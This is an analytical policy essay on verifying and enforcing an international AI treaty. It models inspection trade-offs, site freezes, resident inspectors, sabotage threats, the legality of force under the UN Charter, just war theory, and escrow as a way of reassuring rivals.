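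Gan assigns values to the outcomes for a country deciding whether to cheat. Compliance by both sides is worth 2.5, a successful secret advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. If inspectors catch the country cheating, the result is an open race. If the chance of being caught is 32%, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying. Inspectors can therefore deter this country even though they would miss its programme about two times in three.

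That helps little if the country cheats anyway. The inspectorate would need more than four times as many findings a month to cut the country's chance of success from 68% to 20%. At Gan's assumed cost of monitoring, this would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement.

Gan also finds that an agreement becomes harder to enforce with age. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. In the example, both countries are willing to pay for enough monitoring until month 18.9 if they can respond to a finding immediately, until month 14.8 if responding takes one month, and until month 10.9 if it takes two. Each month of delay in responding shortens the agreement by about four months. These dates depend heavily on the values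 Gan chose for illustration.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other, because superintelligence could endanger its own developer. A state would then cheat only if it thought the other side was too likely to be cheating, rather than whenever it could get away with it. The argument is less convincing for drones or hacking tools, which can benefit their owner without any such danger. But if the argument is right, a false accusation does extra harm, because a state that suffers sanctions despite complying has reason to think the others have given up on the agreement.

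### Weighing a false accusation against a missed violation

Gan assumes that every finding is true. A second model adds the risk of accusing an innocent state. Suppose there is a 30% chance the suspect state is guilty, and that inspectors catch 80% of violators and wrongly accuse 5% of innocent states. Outsiders do not know how far a real programme has got, so suppose also that it has a 3% chance of succeeding each month while the inspectors work. Assume for now that acting before the finding always stops a real programme, and that acting after a finding does too unless the programme has already succeeded.

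The comparison is easiest to follow with 1,000 such cases, of which 300 involve a guilty state and 700 an innocent one.

1. If governments act at once, they stop all 300 programmes but punish 700 innocent states.
2. If they wait two months, 0.97 × 0.97, or about 94%, of the real programmes are still unfinished. That leaves 282. Inspectors catch 80% of them, or 226, so 74 violators escape. They also accuse 5% of the innocent states, which is 35.
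3. If they wait twelve months, only 69% of the programmes are still unfinished. Inspectors catch 167 and 133 escape. The number of false accusations is still 35.

Waiting two months spares 665 innocent states and lets 74 violators escape. It is therefore the better choice unless missing a violator is at least 665 ÷ 74, or about nine, times as bad as punishing an innocent state. For a wait of twelve months, the ratio is 665 ÷ 133, or about five. In general, with a chance of guilt p, a detection rate d, a false accusation rate f, a monthly chance of success h and a wait of t months, the ratio is:

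(1 − p)(1 − f) ÷ (p × [1 − d(1 − h)^t])

A high ratio favours waiting. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Ratio for two months | Ratio for twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| 10% chance of guilt | 35 | 19 |
| 60% chance of guilt | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Inspections catch only 50% of violators | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| A real programme has a 10% chance of success each month | 6.3 | 2.9 |
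| Early action stops 90% of real programmes | 15 | 6.4 |
| Early action stops 80% | 47 | 9.1 |
| Early action stops 70% | Waiting is always better | 15 |
| Early action stops 50% | Waiting is always better | Waiting is always better |

A government that is 60% sure after receiving a tip has a much better case for acting at once than one that is 10% sure, so spending a few days checking the tip against other evidence may be worth more than a faster inspection. The 50% detection rate is a reasonable alternative to test. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that chance of detecting a secret nuclear programme when the technologies for hiding and finding it are evenly matched.

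The last four rows assume that early action can fail but that action after a finding always works. One reason to expect this difference is that more governments would join sanctions based on an impartial finding. If early and later sanctions are equally unreliable, the case for acting early weakens more slowly. With a 50% success rate for both, the ratios are 18 and 10.

A finding would not remove all doubt. If inspectors finished before any programme could succeed, they would accuse 240 guilty states and 35 innocent ones, so about 13% of their accusations would be false. A second team could check the evidence before governments took any action they could not undo.

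People will disagree about how bad a missed violation is. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A reader who had investigated the question replied that the chance was below 10%, mainly because even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a nuclear arsenal. The harm to an innocent state also varies, depending on the penalty. Losing chip deliveries for two months is a nuisance, while bombing a data centre kills people and may start a war. The same sign of a violation could therefore justify a brief freeze but fall far short of justifying an attack.

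The monthly chance of success is also hard to estimate. In answering critics of its draft treaty, MIRI discusses a supervised "shadow" project that would use about as many chips as a hidden one might have. Its progress would suggest how far a violator could have got. MIRI has mixed feelings because the project would do the research the treaty is meant to prevent. That objection is weaker for a narrow military ban, where the project could stop well short of a usable weapon.

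### Freezing the site during the inspection

The argument for waiting is that a mistaken punishment is hard to repair, and governments can be confident but wrong, as the United States was about Iraq's weapons in 2003. But waiting gives a guilty state a strong reason to prolong the inspection. Switching off the suspect site's chips until the inspectors reach a finding would remove much of the benefit of delay. MIRI says such a shutdown is technically straightforward to verify, but costly.

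Suppose a freeze cuts a guilty state's monthly chance of success from 3% to 0.3%. It would not fall to zero because the state may have another site. In the 1,000 cases, a twelve-month inspection would then miss 68 violators instead of 133. A two-month inspection without a freeze misses 74, so a freeze could give inspectors a year to examine difficult evidence at slightly less risk than a rushed inspection.

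The freeze would deprive all 700 innocent states of the use of a site for a year. It is worthwhile if missing a violator is at least 700 ÷ 65, or about eleven, times as bad as freezing an innocent site for that long. For a site that cost $5.7 billion and would last five years, each idle month wastes about $95 million. A treaty could promise that the other parties would share the cost of compensating any state that inspectors clear. This would make up for much of the injustice and make governments think harder before they accused anyone.

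Some harm would be harder to compensate, since a hospital may depend on the site or an army may need it during a crisis. Inspectors could let essential services continue on a small, supervised part of the site, or the state could move them elsewhere before the shutdown. A state might also request freezes to hold back a rival. To prevent this, the inspectorate rather than the accuser should decide whether the cue is strong enough to warrant a freeze, and the freeze should end after a fixed period unless inspectors can justify extending it.

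Article 40 of the UN Charter already allows for something similar to the freeze. Before deciding on sanctions, the Security Council can call on states to accept provisional measures that do not prejudice their rights or claims. A permanent member could veto such a call, so writing the freeze into the treaty would be safer, though it would still have no effect on undiscovered sites.

### Penalties for refusing access

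A state can also defeat the inspection by keeping the inspectors out. Automatic penalties, such as a halt to chip deliveries from the day the deadline passes, would make refusal less attractive. The refusal itself would be the breach, as in North Korea's case.

A refusal is also evidence of guilt. If 70% of guilty states and 10% of innocent ones refused, 210 guilty and 70 innocent states out of the 1,000 would keep inspectors out. A state that refused would then have a 75% chance of being guilty, up from 30%. One in four refusing states would still be innocent, and might have refused because the building contains code-breaking equipment or the government fears spies.

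These 70 states could end the penalty by admitting the inspectors, a remedy that a wrongly accused state usually lacks. That makes the penalty fairer than sanctions for the suspected programme itself, as long as managed access protects unrelated secrets. The penalty should stop when access begins, because otherwise the state would have little reason to allow it. Halting chip deliveries would not stop a programme that is nearly finished, so this penalty works best together with a freeze.

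### Inspectors who never leave

Permanent inspectors, like those at the Votkinsk missile factory, would avoid disputes over access and might notice a violation earlier. In the first model, if they doubled the rate of cues and cut the time to effect from nine months to six, the chance of acting in time would rise from 46% to 78%. They would also know what normal work at the site looks like, which should reduce false accusations.

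MIRI notes that each American nuclear power station has two resident government inspectors. It suggests that the United States and China could similarly place auditors inside each other's AI companies, to confirm that staff who once developed new models now work only on permitted products. Companies already keep much of the information these auditors would need. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments. A secret military laboratory might keep no such records, or keep a false set for visitors.

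Some of the work could start fairly soon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that within two years inspectors could monitor everything entering and leaving a data centre, probably using existing fences and cameras if both sides can control them. Full monitoring is much further off. The most demanding kind of audit combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and continuous monitoring designed to catch deception, and according to an assessment cited by Ansari, it was not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

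Staffing would limit the scheme too. Two inspectors at each of the 335 to 1,325 data centres that draw more than 10 MW would require 670 to 2,650 people, not counting night shifts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a cheaper arrangement in which equipment monitors the chips remotely and inspectors only check random racks for tampering. It also warns against expecting quick agreement. The IAEA settled its model inspection agreement thirteen years after it was founded.

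A host government may worry that a resident inspector would spend years learning its methods. One proposal is to have an AI system do the most sensitive part of the inspection. It would examine code and commands inside the building and report only whether the site was complying. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this speculative but increasingly plausible. The host would need to be sure that the system could not reveal anything else, and the inspectors would need to be sure that the host had not altered it.

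Permanent inspectors can watch only declared sites, so a violator would move its work to a hidden one. The move may still slow the work down. If it doubled the time the programme needed from two years to four, the chance of stopping the programme would rise to 80%, even with the original rate of cues and nine-month delay.

### Sabotage and early strikes

A government that distrusts inspections could try to disable the programme. Hendrycks and colleagues expect major powers to do this if a rival seems close to dominating them through AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back because it expects that the other would otherwise disable its project.

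Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly hostile measures, starting with espionage and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power stations come next, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missile strikes are probably unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage it in the meantime.

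Covert sabotage could give inspectors more time. In the first model, a six-month delay to the programme raises the chance that sanctions arrive in time from 46% to 58%. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, so the target might not realise it had been attacked. But secrecy also removes any check on mistakes. If the AI system was actually meant for hospitals, its developers might never learn why it failed, and the saboteur would never have to defend the evidence it acted on.

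Supporters reply that the threat of sabotage can make inspections more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states would accept inspections to show that their data centres were harmless and so avoid an attack. MIRI describes a similar idea, "verification at gunpoint", in which countries afraid of extinction would threaten to destroy AI infrastructure if its owner refused monitoring. The threat might work on a weak state with a few large sites, but it could make a strong state less willing to accept inspections, because declaring its data centres would give attackers a list of targets.

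Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have criticised threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that pursuing total dominance is the coercive act, and that threatening to stop it is self-defence. That reply depends on the target actually pursuing dominance, but in the second model 70% of the suspects are not breaking the agreement.

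The threat may also become more dangerous over time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better algorithms could eventually let developers advance without big data centres, and that improved security could make projects resistant to hackers and spies. Governments that still wanted to stop a rival would then have only missiles left. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states afraid of a rival's growing power have started preventive wars before. It argues that they probably would not do so over AI, partly because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and partly because the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons.

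A strike can also fail to end a programme. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under construction. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme in earnest. After the 2025 attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of the country's enriched uranium. Bombing a data centre might likewise leave the finished model in the state's hands and destroy the evidence of how it was made.

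### What the UN Charter permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists three exceptions: the affected state's consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an armed attack that is under way or imminent. Even in self-defence, force must be necessary to stop the attack and proportionate to it.

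Corn and Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. A treaty ban would not change this, because a state can break an agreement without being about to attack anyone. The legal tradition on imminence goes back to the *Caroline* affair of 1837, in which British forces destroyed an American ship that was supplying Canadian rebels. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that such an act required an urgent need that left no alternative and no time to deliberate, but a government deciding whether to wait two months for inspectors does have time.

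Some lawyers would relax the imminence requirement for AI, so that a state could use force against a grave threat that is still latent. They rightly note that a decisive advance might leave no later opportunity for defence. But a rival could see almost any large data centre as a latent threat, and it would be judging its own case. Israel said it attacked Osirak to prevent a future nuclear threat, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter.

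The Council has more freedom because it can act against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. Under Article 42, it can authorise force only if it considers that peaceful measures would be inadequate or have proved so, but it does not have to try sanctions first. Because any permanent member can veto such action, the Council can take it only against states that no permanent member protects.

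Cyber sabotage is less clearly illegal. Corn and Jensen think corrupting a rival's training data would probably not amount to force. It could still be unlawful intervention if the aim was to coerce the other state in matters that are its own to decide. An attack that made a power station explode would be much closer to force.

A state harmed by another's breach of a treaty can also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the violator comply. Under rules set out by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, countermeasures must not involve force, must be proportionate and should be reversible as far as possible. These limits favour a freeze over sabotage. A state that takes countermeasures in the mistaken belief that a breach occurred is responsible for the result, which gives governments a reason to wait for an impartial finding.

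Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that international law pays too little attention to the development of military technology before any war begins. This matters because the rules on self-defence apply very late, and a hidden programme may be finished by the time an attack is imminent. An AI treaty could give other states a lawful way to respond to the development itself.

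### Necessity and last resort in just war theory

Just war theory, a body of moral reasoning, usually permits war only as a last resort, with a just cause, legitimate authority, a reasonable prospect of success, and harm in proportion to the good achieved. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) allows a state to strike first only if the enemy clearly intends harm, is actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if the state waited.

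A cue about a data centre rarely shows an intention to attack. Whether waiting adds much danger depends on the numbers. In the second model, a two-month delay raises the chance that a forbidden programme succeeds by just under two percentage points (30% × 6%), which is a weak basis for starting a war. A twelve-month delay raises it by about nine points, which is harder to dismiss if success would mean permanent domination.

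Last resort means that a government should first use the peaceful measures that have a real chance of working. It does not have to try every alternative, however hopeless, and Walzer observed in later work that one can always think of something else to try. If a state has refused inspectors and ignored a freeze, the case for force is stronger, but cutting off its chip supply may still be an option. The other conditions for using force also apply. An attack on one data centre has little prospect of success if the weights are already elsewhere, and a nuclear war would be out of proportion to almost any violation.

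A broad embargo can harm people who have no influence over the programme, as the one on Iraq did. Withholding AI chips from a suspect site harms far fewer people, so governments can justify it on weaker evidence.

### Reducing the fear itself

The pressure to act early comes from fear of what a rival would do with a decisive advance. Delaney explains this with the political scientist James Fearon's theory of why rational states go to war even though both would usually be better off with a bargain. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misstate it. Inspections can help with that. The second reason is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain later. A state with overwhelming power could break any earlier promise, and nobody could punish it.

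Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises are weak evidence, because an aggressive government would make them too. It would also gladly spend money to show good faith if that helped it avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. To be convincing, a signal has to set the government back more if it breaks its word than if it keeps it.

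Patell and Guest therefore consider escrow, in which a neutral party holds a state's valuable assets and returns them only if the state behaves. A state could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, and a mechanism that would automatically destroy or lock important national assets after a first strike. They call these ideas speculative and see little political support for them today.

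Patell and Guest raise serious objections themselves. A deposit that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer, and a country with overwhelming power might take its deposit back by force. A more aggressive government may also have replaced the one that made the promise. Patell and Guest reply that complete reassurance may be unnecessary. A rival that already doubts whether a decisive advance is possible, or whether the United States would abuse it, might need only a little more confidence to decide against war.

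Escrow might work better for a suspect state during an inspection than as a permanent guarantee. Patell and Guest find it hard to say when a state should get its assets back, but here the inspectors' finding would settle the date. The deposit would also need to hold its value only for months rather than decades. A state that was hiding a programme might still accept losing its deposit if it expected the programme to succeed before the finding. It could also hardly promise to use the programme with restraint while denying that it existed.

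Other states can also make themselves harder to dominate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience to deter conflict over AI. In the first model, the chance of stopping a hidden programme would rise from 46% to 68% if secure power grids, protected military networks and good defensive software meant it needed three years instead of two to gain a decisive advance. These defences would also offer some protection against a programme that inspectors never found, and states could build them without accusing an innocent state.
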